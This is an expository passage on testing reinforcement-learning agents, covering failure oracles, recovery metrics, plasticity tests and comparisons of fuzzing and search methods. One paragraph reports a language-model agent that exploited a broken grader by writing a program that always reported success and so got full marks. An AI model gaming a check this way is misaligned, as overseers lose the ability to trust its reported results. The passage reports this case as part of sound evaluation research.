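A failure reveals a weakness only if some agent could have succeeded. A search for failures will readily find impossible scenarios, because every agent fails in them. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* keeps a failure only if at least one policy from a set passes the same test case. In its experiments on four small video games, roughly 40% to 90% of failures met this condition, depending on the game and the search method. The remaining test cases may have been impossible, or merely too hard for the available policies.

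Kang and colleagues use a single stronger policy for the same purpose and count a crash only if that policy completes the task. Suppose the tested agent crashes in all three of a set of parking layouts. Only the crashes in layouts that the stronger policy completes would count as failures.

| Layout | Can any car park there? | Stronger policy | Counted as a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal slot, angled approach | Yes | parks | Yes |
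| Slot narrower than the car | No | hits a car | No, correctly |
| Normal slot behind a pillar | Yes | hits the pillar | No, wrongly |

The check correctly removes the narrow slot. It also removes the slot behind the pillar, which is a real failure that both policies share, so the tester sees one failure instead of two. Failures lost this way are likely to be the most difficult ones, and there will be more of them if the policies learned from similar data.

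In CARLA, the stronger policy that Kang and colleagues used fails in 2.5% of random scenarios, and the agent under test fails in 7.2%. If the agent also failed in every scenario where the stronger policy failed, and all those scenarios were solvable, the check would discard about a third of the agent's real failures. The stronger policies for MountainCar and BipedalWalker had no failures in random testing, so the problem should be smaller there, though a guided search could still find scenarios where they fail.

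Using several comparison policies with different designs reduces the loss, but every extra policy means more episodes. Testers can also train the agent further on the scenarios it failed. Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, did this with parking, walking and driving agents and found that the agents could learn to handle the failures, which is good evidence that the scenarios were possible. If an agent doesn't learn to handle a scenario, however, the training may have been too short.

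*Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) proposes rewinding a simulated drive to shortly before the crash and letting a modified version of the driving software take over. If the modified version avoids the crash, the failure was avoidable. The rewind has to be short, since a long one could turn the episode into a different drive, but a short rewind can miss earlier mistakes. A car that enters a blind bend too fast may be unable to avoid a crash in the last second, even though it could easily have slowed down ten seconds earlier.

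None of these checks proves that a scenario is impossible, so it is safer to keep unconfirmed failures in a separate list than to delete them. An engineer can then review a sample to see how many were real.

### Training a challenger from the agent's own tests

Training a good comparison policy from scratch can take as long as training the original agent. He and colleagues avoid most of this cost by training it on records of the agent's own tests, which they call self-referential differential testing. Their method has three steps:

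1. Search for crashes for two hours and record every state, action and reward.
2. Train a second policy, the challenger, on these records without running any new episodes. The challenger can learn to combine the best parts of different episodes, so it can sometimes beat the agent that produced them.
3. Spend another two hours running both policies from the same starting states, and report a bug whenever the challenger earns more reward.

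A bug is a start from which *R*(challenger) > *R*(agent) + *δ*, where *R* is the total reward and *δ* is the smallest difference the tester cares about. In the last step, the search favours starts that lead to unfamiliar states, give the challenger a large advantage or make the two policies behave differently.

He and colleagues tried this on five simulated control tasks and found an average of 2,518 bugs per task. This was, on average, 50.2% more than the best of three existing search methods found on each task. The other methods used the same challenger and the same amount of time, so the improvement came from choosing better starting states. The challenger could reveal bugs even when it was the weaker policy overall. In Acrobot, it averaged −84, compared with the agent's −81, but still did better than the agent from 5,450 starting states.

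The number of bugs is less alarming than it sounds. He and colleagues set *δ* to zero, so any advantage counted, however small. In MountainCar, the agent loses one point per step, so getting out of the valley one step sooner was enough. The 3,752 bugs there came from only about 58 distinct parts of the starting range, and the agent's behaviour in them fell into three or four patterns.

Still, the differences were useful. After He and colleagues trained the agents further on the episodes that the challenger had won, the number of known scenarios that caused crashes fell by 74% to 100%, depending on the task. A new search also found fewer crashes than before, although the drop was smaller. For a simulated one-legged robot, the count fell from 154 to 106.

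The basic method assumes that neither the policies nor the simulator behaves randomly. If one policy beats the other even once, a better result was possible, so the scenario was not impossible. For a version of the one-legged robot in random wind, He and colleagues ran both policies five times from each start and required a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. They found 88 bugs this way, compared with 32 for the next-best method. Some may be false alarms, because a search that makes many comparisons at the 5% level will find a few differences by chance.

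A challenger's failure to beat the agent does not confirm that the agent is close to optimal, although He and colleagues argue that it does. The challenger learns only from what the agent did, so it can have the same blind spots, and it may be poorly trained in situations the first search seldom reached. He and colleagues acknowledge this risk and treat their bug counts as a lower bound. The challenger's failure is stronger evidence if it has already beaten agents with known faults.

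### Checking the oracle before the search

The oracle is usually a program, and it can have bugs. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a task that required a language-model agent to write a replacement for an existing program that compares software version numbers. The oracle checked whether the two programs gave the same answers. But the original was broken and reported success for every comparison, even obviously false ones. The agent noticed this, wrote a program that always reported success, and received full marks.

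Language-model agents are especially hard to judge because a request can have many good answers. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that the right answer may also depend on who is asking, such as a product manager or a technical lead. An oracle needs to accept different wordings to avoid reporting false failures, but still be strict enough to catch real ones.

A tester can look for such faults by deliberately breaking the oracle. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) planted 21 different defects in the scoring programs for each of three sets of tasks: the retail and airline parts of an agent benchmark, and a set written for the study. Eight automatic checks detected 56 of the 63 defects, and six of the other seven cases were unresolved.

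*ProbeAgent* (2026) builds some of this protection into each test by validating it before the agent attempts it. Each test consists of an environment, an instruction, a program that checks the result and a reference solution. For a parking agent, a tester can do a similar validation by hand in an afternoon by driving the simulated car into the slot, then into a neighbouring car, then leaving it standing in the lane, and checking that the oracle passes only the first episode.

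## Measuring how an agent recovers from a disturbance

A pass or fail result shows little about how an agent recovers from a disturbance. In the Super Mario tests from *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, an agent that jumps clear of a pit at once gets the same result as one that hovers at the edge for all 40 steps. Recovery speed matters more for agents that work for days at a time, because a second fault may occur before the agent has recovered from the first.

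### Reading a performance curve

To measure recovery, testers plot performance over time. The curve starts at a normal level, drops after the disturbance, reaches a lowest point and then usually rises again. Four quantities summarize it:

- depth of the drop = the normal level minus the lowest level;
- time to recover = the time from the start of the disturbance until performance is back at an acceptable level and stays there;
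- area lost = the shortfall from the normal level, added up over the whole period after the disturbance;
- final level = performance when the observation ends.

Suppose two agents direct traffic in identical car parks, and each normally parks ten cars a minute. At the start of minute 3, a lane closes in each car park and the agents have to find other routes.

| Minute | 1–2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7–12 | Total cars |
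|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A, cars per minute | 10 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 100 |
| Agent B, cars per minute | 10 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 100 |

Each agent averages 8.3 cars a minute and parks 20 fewer cars than normal. A test oracle that requires 90 cars in 12 minutes would pass both. But agent A's rate drops by eight cars a minute and is back to normal after four minutes, while agent B's drops by only two and never recovers. If a queue would block a main road, agent B is probably the better choice. If the lane will stay closed all day, agent A is better, because agent B would keep parking 120 fewer cars an hour than normal.

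The comparison also depends on when the tester stops watching. After minute 6, agent A has lost 20 cars and agent B only eight. After minute 24, agent A has still lost 20, but agent B has lost 44. The result also depends on what level counts as acceptable. If eight cars a minute is enough, agent B never needed to recover. Testers should therefore decide the acceptable level and how long to observe before the test starts, and watch for long enough that a slow agent either recovers or settles at a new level.

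In many tasks, the normal level of performance changes even without a disturbance, as when fewer cars arrive at night. The tester can then run the same scenario with and without the disturbance and measure the gap between the two performance curves.

### A power-grid agent with false measurements

Tjhay and colleagues used such paired runs to test an agent that prevents overloaded lines in a power grid, mainly by changing how the lines connect at substations. They ran it in Grid2Op, an open-source simulator, on a small standard network. Each step represents five minutes, and an episode lasts 8,064 steps, or 28 days, unless the grid fails first.

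The disturbances left the grid itself alone and changed only the measurements that the agent received. Three programs produced them:

- *Random faults* imitate broken sensors. At each step, with probability *p*, the program picks one measurement and either sets it to zero or multiplies it by a random factor. The fault lasts 30 minutes on average.
- *The gradient attack* shifts the measurements at every step, by at most 10%, in the directions that make the agent's preferred action look worst. To find those directions, the program moves each measurement slightly up and down and records how the agent's score for the action changes. Tjhay and colleagues chose 10% because earlier research had found that the grid's usual error checks miss changes up to that size.
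- *The learned attack* comes from a second agent, which reinforcement learning has trained to choose the most damaging moment and type of attack. It can use the 10% shifts, replace measurements with zero or a very large number, or wait.

For robustness, Tjhay and colleagues measured how much reward the agent lost, how long the grid survived and how many of the agent's actions changed. They also calculated the reward per action, since an agent can keep its total reward by making many extra switches, which cost money. For resilience, they used the area between the two reward curves and two times:

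degradation time = *t*(lowest reward) − *t*(start of the disturbance)

restoration time = *t*(highest later reward) − *t*(lowest reward)

They timed the recovery of the grid's physical state in the same way, by comparing its values in the disturbed and undisturbed runs. All the results are averages over 35 episodes.

| Disturbance | Actions changed per 1,000 steps | Degradation time (steps) | Restoration time (steps) | Area lost per 1,000 steps | Restoration time of the grid's state (steps) |
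|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random faults, *p* = 20% | 6.1 | 479 | 527 | 47 | 331 |
| Random faults, *p* = 100% | 33.7 | 431 | 405 | 78 | 304 |
| Gradient attack | 1.7 | 476 | 467 | 10 | 452 |
| Learned attack | 53.4 | 424 | 518 | 109 | 1,057 |

Under most of the random faults and the gradient attack, the agent kept more than 90% of its normal reward and survival time. The learned attack cut both to below 30%, but the reward curve hardly shows the damage. The attack's degradation and restoration times are ordinary, and its lost area is smaller than the 146 produced by random faults at *p* = 40%. One likely reason is that a blackout ends the episode, so the curve leaves out the time lost afterwards. Another is that restoration time is measured up to the highest later reward, even if that reward is still poor. Only the grid's state stands out, with a restoration time of nearly four days. A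 recovery report therefore also needs the number of episodes in which the agent never recovered.

Small differences in the area lost are not reliable either. As *p* rose from 20% to 100% in equal steps, the area was 47, 146, 55, 111 and 78, with no clear trend. The depth of a drop also does not predict the time to recover. In one episode of the learned attack, the grid took about 20 steps to recover from a large deviation but about 200 to recover from a smaller one.

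The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust but does not specify how to measure this. The requirement does not apply yet, because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. By October 2026, only one standard had appeared, and it covers quality management. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) compares the Act's legal terms with machine-learning research to help the people writing the remaining standards. For now, testers have to choose their own metrics and pass marks. Tjhay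 and colleagues propose setting the pass marks together with the people who make the decisions, but have not yet done so.

### The cost of recovery for household robots

An agent can recover quickly but waste a lot of effort doing so. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System*, published in August 2026, measures this effort for ten robot-control systems on 400 simulated household tasks, such as finding and carrying objects. The disturbances changed the robot's physical surroundings, the objects or the wording of the instructions.

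The measurement starts when the robot departs from its normal course and ends when its performance is acceptable again. At each step, the method looks for three kinds of excess: extra planning, extra physical effort such as repeated attempts, and lost progress or added risk. The normal amounts come from reference episodes at the same stage of similar tasks. A step that takes less effort than normal counts as zero, so savings cannot cancel out waste. The method then combines the three into one intensity, *g*, and calculates

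recovery cost = (1/*W*) × sum over the recovery steps of *d* × *g*

Here *d* is the duration of the step divided by its normal duration, and *W* is the amount of work that would normally remain when the disturbance begins. Suppose a robot drops a cup when 20 units of work remain, and recovers in ten steps of normal duration with an intensity of 4. The recovery cost is 10 × 4 / 20 = 2. If it drops the cup when 5 units remain, the same recovery costs 8. Recovery costs are therefore comparable only if the disturbances come at similar points in the tasks.

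In successful episodes, physical disturbances raised the average recovery cost from 11.6 to 36.3. The systems differed much more in recovery cost than in success.

| System | Tasks completed | Recovery cost | Stress capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoPAL | 55.8% | 11.9 | 0.85 |
| Reflexion | 56.3% | 57.3 | 0.66 |
| AgentEvolver | 48.8% | 19.2 | 0.21 |
| ReAct | 38.5% | 6.5 | 0.50 |

Stress capacity is the most severe disturbance, on a scale from 0 to 1, at which a system still meets minimum standards for progress, recovery cost, stability and safety. CoPAL and Reflexion complete almost the same share of tasks, but Reflexion's recovery cost is nearly five times as high. ReAct has the lowest recovery cost of all ten systems and one of the lower success rates. Recovery cost may be calculated only when a system returns to acceptable performance. If so, ReAct's recovery cost could be low because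 it excludes the hardest disturbances, from which ReAct never recovered.

Reducing the recovery cost can also reduce task completion. One modification detected problems such as repeated tool failures and outdated object locations, and gave the robot's planner hints for dealing with them. It cut the recovery cost from 59.1 to 33.7, but average task completion fell from 89% to 82%. Another modification, meant to help under severe stress, raised completion from 83% to 92% but increased the recovery cost from 36.7 to 99.6. A buyer would need to decide which matters more, which is difficult because the recovery cost has no everyday unit such as minutes or dropped cups.

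### Adapting to a changed environment by further learning

Some agents continue to learn after release, so their policy can change in response to a disturbance. Biagiola and Tonella (2022), in *Testing the Plasticity of Reinforcement Learning Based Systems*, present a tool called AlphaTest for checking whether such an agent can adapt to a lasting change. For CartPole, the pole-balancing task, a test works like this:

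1. Change the environment, for example by lengthening the pole, and train the agent there for half its original training time.
2. Check whether its reward is within 20% of the required level. CartPole normally requires an average of 475, so 380 is enough.
3. If the agent has adapted, return it to the original environment. If its reward there is more than 5% below the required level, it has partly forgotten the original task.

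Because training involves chance, AlphaTest trains the agent three times in each environment and counts the adaptation as successful if most runs succeed. Each test therefore takes a lot of computation, so the tool concentrates on the boundary between changes the agent can adapt to and those it cannot. It increases the change until the agent fails to adapt, then repeatedly halves the gap between a change that led to success and one that led to failure until the two are nearly the same. From these results it estimates the adaptation volume, which is the share of the whole range of environments that the agent can adapt to.

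Biagiola and Tonella compared three common training algorithms, PPO, SAC and DQN, while changing two properties of each task.

| Task and changes | Algorithm | Adaptation volume | Share of these in which the agent still does the original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: pole length and friction | PPO | 29% | 95% |
| | SAC | 12% | 86% |
| | DQN | 27% | 76% |
| MountainCar: engine force and gravity | PPO | 1.0% | 55% |
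| | SAC | 0.2% | 82% |
| | DQN | 0.4% | 80% |

In MountainCar, the agent trained with PPO adapted to the most changes but also forgot the original task most often. Biagiola and Tonella suggest that SAC and DQN forget less because they keep replaying stored experience. Replay cannot fully explain the difference, since PPO forgot least in CartPole.

The adaptation volume depends on the range that the tester chooses. Adding longer poles would lower it without any change in the agent, so a volume of 29% does not mean that the agent would adapt to 29% of the changes it meets in use. The volume also depends on the training time. When Biagiola and Tonella doubled the training time for the weakest algorithm in each of four tasks, the adaptation volume rose by 35% on average, but the share of cases in which the agent could still do the original task fell by 10%. A short test can therefore underestimate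 both adaptation and forgetting.

AlphaTest also applies only one change to each trained agent, while an agent in use may face many in succession. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an agent that played a repeating cycle of Atari games, switching games every 20 million frames. It kept what it had learned at every switch, but gradually lost its ability to learn. An agent that will keep learning for years therefore needs a test with several changes in a row. Article 15 of the AI Act, in the text published by the European Commission, has a rule for systems that continue to learn, but it concerns biased outputs that feed back into later inputs. Forgetting would fit better under the article's general requirement for consistent performance throughout a system's life.

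### Comparing agents with different starting levels

Many robustness scores compare an agent only with itself. Lassiter and Bent list several with the form

robustness = min(success rate under disturbance / normal success rate, 1)

Suppose one agent normally completes 90% of its tasks and completes 72% with faulty sensors, so its score, the ratio of the second rate to the first, is 0.8. Another agent completes 20% normally and 19% with the same faults, for a score of 0.95. The second agent looks more robust, even though it completes about a quarter as many tasks as the first under the disturbance. The tester can avoid this confusion by reporting both success rates with the ratio.

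Recovery curves have the same weakness, because an agent that performs poorly before a disturbance can drop only a little. An agent that never parks a car shows no drop. It is safer to measure every agent against one level based on what its users need, such as nine cars a minute, and to count an agent that never reaches that level as not having recovered.

The choice of disturbance can matter even more than the starting level. The power-grid agent, for example, had very different results under the gradient and learned attacks. Records of real faults are a good source of disturbances, and the tester can increase the severity of each one until the agent no longer recovers. A single average recovery time would not show that limit. If a parking agent recovers within three seconds when its camera tilts by two degrees but never recovers from a tilt of three degrees, the report should give both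 results.

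## Searching by random testing, fuzzing and evolution

Once a tester has defined the scenarios and the failures, they must choose which scenarios to run. The simplest method is random testing, in which the tester draws a scenario at random, runs the agent, records the result and repeats. It needs no tuning, and the episodes can run in parallel because none depends on another. If the scenarios are drawn from the operating distribution, the results also give a failure rate. A guided search gives up some of these advantages to try to find failures sooner, but it does not always succeed.

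### What a guided search has to beat

If an agent fails with probability *p*, random testing takes 1/*p* episodes on average to find the first failure. For an agent that fails once in 1,000 episodes, the average is 1,000, but the number varies widely between attempts. One attempt in ten will find a failure within about 105 episodes, so a guided search that finds one in 100 episodes on its first try gives little evidence that it is better than random testing. Even an average over 20 random-testing attempts has a standard error of about 22%.

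A guided search also spends time choosing each scenario. If choosing takes as long as running the agent, the search completes half as many episodes per hour, so the proportion that end in failure must be at least twice as high to make up for it. An extra tenth of a second per scenario matters a great deal when an episode takes a tenth of a second, but hardly at all for a parking agent whose episodes take 30 seconds.

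These two comparisons, per episode and per hour, can lead to opposite conclusions. Kang and colleagues found that researchers often leave random testing out of their experiments, so many studies make neither comparison.

### How MDPFuzz works

Fuzzing began as a way of testing ordinary software by feeding it random inputs until it crashed. Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021), in *MDPFuzz*, adapted the idea to decision-making agents. Their program keeps a pool of scenarios, called seeds, and makes new scenarios by changing the seeds slightly. It works as follows:

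1. Fill the pool with random scenarios. Run the agent in each one, shift the scenario slightly and run the agent again. The seed's sensitivity is |*r* − *r′*| / (size of the shift), where *r* and *r′* are the total rewards before and after the shift.
2. Pick a seed, with a probability proportional to its sensitivity.
3. Mutate the seed by adding a small random change, and check that the new scenario is valid.
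4. Run the agent. If it fails, save the scenario in the list of failures.
5. If it passes, add the new scenario to the pool when the reward is lower than the seed's or when the episode is unlike earlier ones. Then return to step 2.

Suppose that moving a parked car by 10 centimetres lowers the parking agent's reward from 80 to 50 in one layout and from 80 to 70 in another. The sensitivities are 300 and 100 per metre, so MDPFuzz picks the first layout three times as often. If a mutation of that layout then earns a reward of 45, the new layout joins the pool and later mutations start from it. The search can therefore approach a collision in small steps, even if none of the original layouts was close to one.

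To decide whether an episode is unlike earlier ones, MDPFuzz estimates how densely the earlier episodes cover the same states:

density = *p*(*s*₀) × product over all steps *t* of *p*(*s*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁) / *p*(*s*ₜ)

Here *p*(*s*ₜ) is the density of a single state and *p*(*s*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁) is the density of two successive states. Pairs are enough because the model is a Markov decision process. Two Gaussian mixture models estimate these densities by describing a cloud of points as several overlapping bell-shaped clusters. An episode with a density below 0.01 counts as "fresh".

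Pang and colleagues ran MDPFuzz for 12 hours on each of five agents, including two driving agents in CARLA and a system that steers aircraft away from each other. MDPFuzz found an average of 81 to 162 crashes per agent. It found fewer without the freshness rule, which they took as strong evidence that the rule helps.

Pang and colleagues did not compare either version with random testing, so the counts are hard to interpret. In BipedalWalker, 124 of about 6,600 mutated scenarios (1.9%) led to a crash. Kang and colleagues later found crashes in 1.8% of random tests on a publicly available BipedalWalker agent trained with the same algorithm, so the search may have contributed less than the count suggests. However, the set-ups may differ, and Pang and colleagues report almost no crashes among their own random starting scenarios.

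### A replication without the freshness rule

Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, found several faults in the original code. In Coop Navi, a game in which three agents have to reach landmarks without colliding, the pool stored the end of each episode instead of its start, so new tests began where old ones had finished. In BipedalWalker, about 20% of the mutations changed nothing. The code included the version without freshness only for BipedalWalker, and even there it wasted time calculating densities that it never used.

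After fixing these faults, Mazouni and Gotlieb repeated the 12-hour experiments on four tasks. The version without freshness found more failures on all of them except CARLA, partly because it was faster. On most tasks, it ran the same number of tests in less than half the time.

To remove the effect of speed, they rewrote both versions from scratch and gave each 5,000 tests on seven tasks. The simpler version found at least as many failures on every task, including 175% more on the aircraft system and 33% more in CARLA. Trying twenty settings of the freshness models made little difference. The freshness models probably didn't help because an unfamiliar episode can be safe, so searching for unfamiliar episodes uses up tests without bringing the agent closer to failure. The freshness calculation can also be very slow. Lin and colleagues measured it at about 553 seconds per test on a simulated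 humanoid robot and had to switch it off.

The remaining part of MDPFuzz is a simple rule that mutates sensitive scenarios and keeps those that lower the reward. This rule beat random testing on six of the seven tasks. On the seventh, Lunar Lander, where the agent has to land a spacecraft, it only matched random testing. The Lunar Lander agent was the most reliable of the seven, failing in about 0.5% of scenarios. Mazouni and Gotlieb tested four million evenly spaced scenarios and found that its failures were clustered in certain regions, which should have favoured a guided search.

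### Breeding episodes with STARLA

Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, combines and alters the best ones, and repeats this over many generations. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, present a method called STARLA that breeds whole episodes instead of scenarios. It prefers episodes that meet any of three conditions:

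- the total reward is low;
- a failure predictor gives the episode a high probability of failure;
- the agent was unsure, meaning that its preferred action was only slightly more probable than its next choice.

STARLA combines two episodes by cutting each in the middle and exchanging the ends. The cuts must come at states that look alike to the agent, or the joined episode would make no sense. To compare states, STARLA uses *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total future reward the agent expects after taking action *a* in state *s*. Two states match if, for every action, *Q*(*s*, *a*)/*d* rounds up to the same whole number in both. With *d* = 1, expected rewards of 7.2 and 7.9 match, but 7.9 and 8.1 do not. A larger *d* makes matches easier to find but less exact.

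Exchanging the ends of episodes requires no simulation, so STARLA can produce thousands of candidates with little computation. It then runs the most promising ones to check that the agent would behave as planned. If the agent departs from the planned episode, STARLA shows it the planned state in place of the real one, and rejects the episode only if the agent still chooses a different action. Zolfagharian and colleagues justify this substitution by noting that the two states are usually very similar and real sensors are noisy. Some of the failures STARLA finds may therefore depend on a small sensor error as well as on the starting conditions.

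In CartPole, STARLA found 2,367 failures on average, compared with 1,789 for random testing with the same number of episodes (5,441). In MountainCar, it found 466 and random testing found 390, with 2,948 episodes each. These episode counts leave out the 1,500 random episodes that STARLA needs to start. When Zolfagharian and colleagues included them, STARLA's advantage fell from 32% to 25% in CartPole and from 19% to 11% in MountainCar.

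Both agents were unreliable. The CartPole agent failed in about a third of random episodes, so a tester could have found failures without a search. STARLA may also do worse on more reliable agents, because its failure predictor learns from examples of failure. In CartPole, 733 of the 2,111 training episodes were failures. An agent that fails once in 1,000 episodes would produce about two failures in the same number of episodes. Zolfagharian and colleagues also accept that random testing may work better in simple environments with fast simulators.

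The number of failures found may understate STARLA's value, though. Decision trees trained on its results give readable rules for when the agent fails, and such a rule is more useful to an engineer than another hundred examples of the same failure. One rule describes a cart close to the right-hand end of its track with the pole leaning sharply to the right. The agent has to push the cart further right to catch the pole, which sends the cart off the end.

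### Searching for different kinds of failure

In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) argue that testers should look for varied failures rather than as many failures as possible. They use quality-diversity search, a kind of evolutionary search that robotics researchers developed to find many different ways of doing a task.

The tester first chooses a few measurements that describe the agent's behaviour. For a parking agent, these could be the time taken and the number of times the car changes direction. Dividing each of these two measurements into ten ranges gives a grid of 100 cells. The search mutates a stored scenario, runs the agent and finds the cell that matches its behaviour. If the cell is empty, the search stores the new scenario there. If the cell already has a scenario, the search keeps whichever one gave the agent the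 lower reward. At the end, the grid holds the worst case found for each type of behaviour, and the tester picks out those that the oracle classifies as failures.

This version is called MAP-Elites. Mazouni and colleagues also tried Novelty Search, which searches only for new behaviour, regardless of reward. On three tasks, the quality-diversity methods found more varied failures than MDPFuzz-style testing without needing more tests. However, the result depends on which measurements are used. For example, a grid based on time and changes of direction would not distinguish a car that hits a wall from one that hits a child if both took equally long and turned equally often.

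Three other methods look for variety without a grid:

- *CureFuzz* uses curiosity. One neural network learns to predict the output of another, fixed network. Its predictions are poor for unfamiliar situations, so a large error marks a scenario as worth exploring.
- *SeqDivFuzz* compares the states in an episode with those in earlier episodes while the agent is still running, and stops the episode early if they are too similar.
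- *G-Model* uses a diffusion model, the type of neural network behind many image generators. The model learns what ordinary scenarios look like and then generates new ones that should lead to unusual endings.

All three have to train or run an extra model, which takes time away from testing the agent.

### When reward no longer points to failures

Most of these searches use low reward as a sign that failure is near. Lin and colleagues, in their June 2026 study of failure-based testing, show that this sign can be misleading with well-trained agents. In CartPole, every episode in which the pole stays up for 500 steps earns exactly 500 points, so reward can't distinguish an easy success from a near failure. In Lunar Lander, the rewards vary, but some of the lowest among the successful landings come from a region far from the failures, so a search that follows them goes in the wrong direction.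 In MountainCar, low rewards do surround the failures and are a good guide to them.

Lin and colleagues propose using knowledge of the task instead. In their method, Prior Random Testing (PRT), the tester first says which value of each number should make the task hardest, such as a high initial speed in CartPole. PRT then spreads the tests evenly over all the scenarios but starts with those expected to be hard.

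PRT spreads the tests out by placing each new one in the largest gap. Suppose a scenario has one number between 0 and 1, and the existing tests are at 0.3 and 0.8. A test halfway between them, at 0.55, would be 0.25 from its nearest neighbour, while a test at 0 would be 0.3 away. PRT therefore places the next test at or near 0, with some randomness in the exact position. When a scenario has many numbers, finding the emptiest spot exactly would take too long. PRT instead sets one number at a time, starting with the one that has the largest gap, and after each step uses only the existing tests with similar values.

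This procedure reaches the edges of the range early, which suits tasks where extreme values are the hardest. In MountainCar, the hardest start should be near the bottom of the valley with no speed, which is in the middle of the range, so Lin and colleagues swap the middle and the edges.

They compared PRT with five other methods on agents that failed in 56 to 226 of 100,000 random tests. The table gives the number of tests before the first failure, averaged over 20 attempts. Humanoid is a simulated walking robot whose starting pose has 47 adjustable numbers.

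| Method | CartPole | Lunar Lander | MountainCar | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRT | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| Quality-diversity search | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |

PRT needed 58% to 87% fewer tests than random testing. In CartPole, where the reward does not help guide the search, MDPFuzz needed almost five times as many tests as random testing. Its excellent result in MountainCar does not count all the tests involved, because MDPFuzz first received 2,000 random scenarios that the agent had passed. At that agent's failure rate, 2,000 random tests would have had about a 67% chance of revealing a failure. In Humanoid, the differences between PRT and both CureFuzz and quality-diversity search could be due to chance.

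PRT depends on the tester's guess about what is hard. In MountainCar, the failures lay to one side of the predicted point, which is probably why PRT did less well there. Lin and colleagues found that agents trained with different algorithms tended to have clusters of failures in similar places, so a good guess can work for several agents. But they also found isolated failures elsewhere, which PRT reaches only through its even spread of tests. Tests at the edges of the range also combine extreme values that may almost never occur together in ordinary use.

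PRT does not use the results of earlier tests to choose new ones, so the tester can generate the whole list in advance and divide it among many computers. The tester can also run the same list on another agent, which allows a more direct comparison than most failure searches do.

### Six methods under the same conditions

The most thorough comparison so far is the July 2026 study by Kang and colleagues. They ran random testing and five guided methods for 12 hours on each of three tasks, with five runs per method and the same initial scenarios. QDFuzz is their name for quality-diversity search. They used an updated version of MDPFuzz because of the replication's findings, so the MDPFuzz results are not evidence for the original freshness rule. They counted only crashes that a stronger policy avoided.

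| Method | Crashes in MountainCar | Crashes in BipedalWalker | Crashes in CARLA | Crashes per 100 tests in BipedalWalker | Behaviour clusters in CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 | 1.8 | 6.2 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 | 1.0 | 10.4 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 | 1.1 | 7.4 |
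| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 | 1.3 | 8.4 |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes on every task, but in MountainCar it beat random testing by only 2%. Random testing came second in both simpler tasks. In CARLA, where each scenario is defined by many more numbers and each test takes about 18 seconds, three guided methods did better than random testing and two did worse.

**What counts as a unique crash.** The table counts "unique" crashes, but the definition is loose. Two crashes count separately if their starting conditions or the paths to the crash differ at all, so a car that hits the same wall from two positions a centimetre apart adds two unique crashes. This definition seems to remove hardly any duplicates. In BipedalWalker, 1.8% of random tests produced a unique crash, which is close to the agent's 1.6% failure rate in a separate random sample.

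The behaviour clusters are a better guide to variety. Kang and colleagues clustered the crashes in each run by the agent's path, such as its positions and movements. In examples from BipedalWalker, the robot fell forwards in one cluster and backwards in another, which suggested that the clusters were meaningful. In CARLA, MDPFuzz's crashes formed two clusters in every run, while random testing found about half as many crashes but they formed six or seven clusters. Two is probably the lowest number the clustering method can give, so MDPFuzz may have found a single problem hundreds of times. The gap was smaller in BipedalWalker, with 13.0 clusters for MDPFuzz and 15.8 for random testing.

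MDPFuzz's results in CARLA varied widely between runs. It found 291 crashes on average, with a standard deviation of about 160, or 55% of the average. With only five runs, the 95% confidence interval for that average extends from roughly 90 to 490, which includes random testing's average of 157. QDFuzz and SeqDivFuzz varied even more, while random testing varied by less than 5%. Kang and colleagues report that MDPFuzz's lead is statistically significant, but they give one result for all three tasks together, so the evidence for its lead in CARLA alone is weak. A single run of MDPFuzz may also find far fewer crashes than its average.

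**The effect of speed.** A 12-hour limit favors fast methods. In BipedalWalker, QDFuzz produced 5.6 crashes per 100 tests, compared with 3.3 for MDPFuzz, but found fewer in total because it completed only about 132,000 tests, compared with MDPFuzz's 359,000. If each episode had taken 0.2 seconds longer, QDFuzz would have found as many crashes as MDPFuzz, assuming that its crash rate and the time it spends choosing scenarios stayed the same. SeqDivFuzz completed only 7,413 tests, compared with 444,764 for random testing, because comparing episodes is slow.

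In the two simpler tasks, CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz also stopped well before the 12 hours were up, because they discard seeds and eventually run out. CureFuzz found 1,000 crashes in every BipedalWalker run, exactly the number of seeds it started with, so it probably discards a seed after its first crash. Its total reflects that rule more than the value of curiosity. A small number of crashes can also be useful, since those from SeqDivFuzz were the most reliable for repairing the agent.

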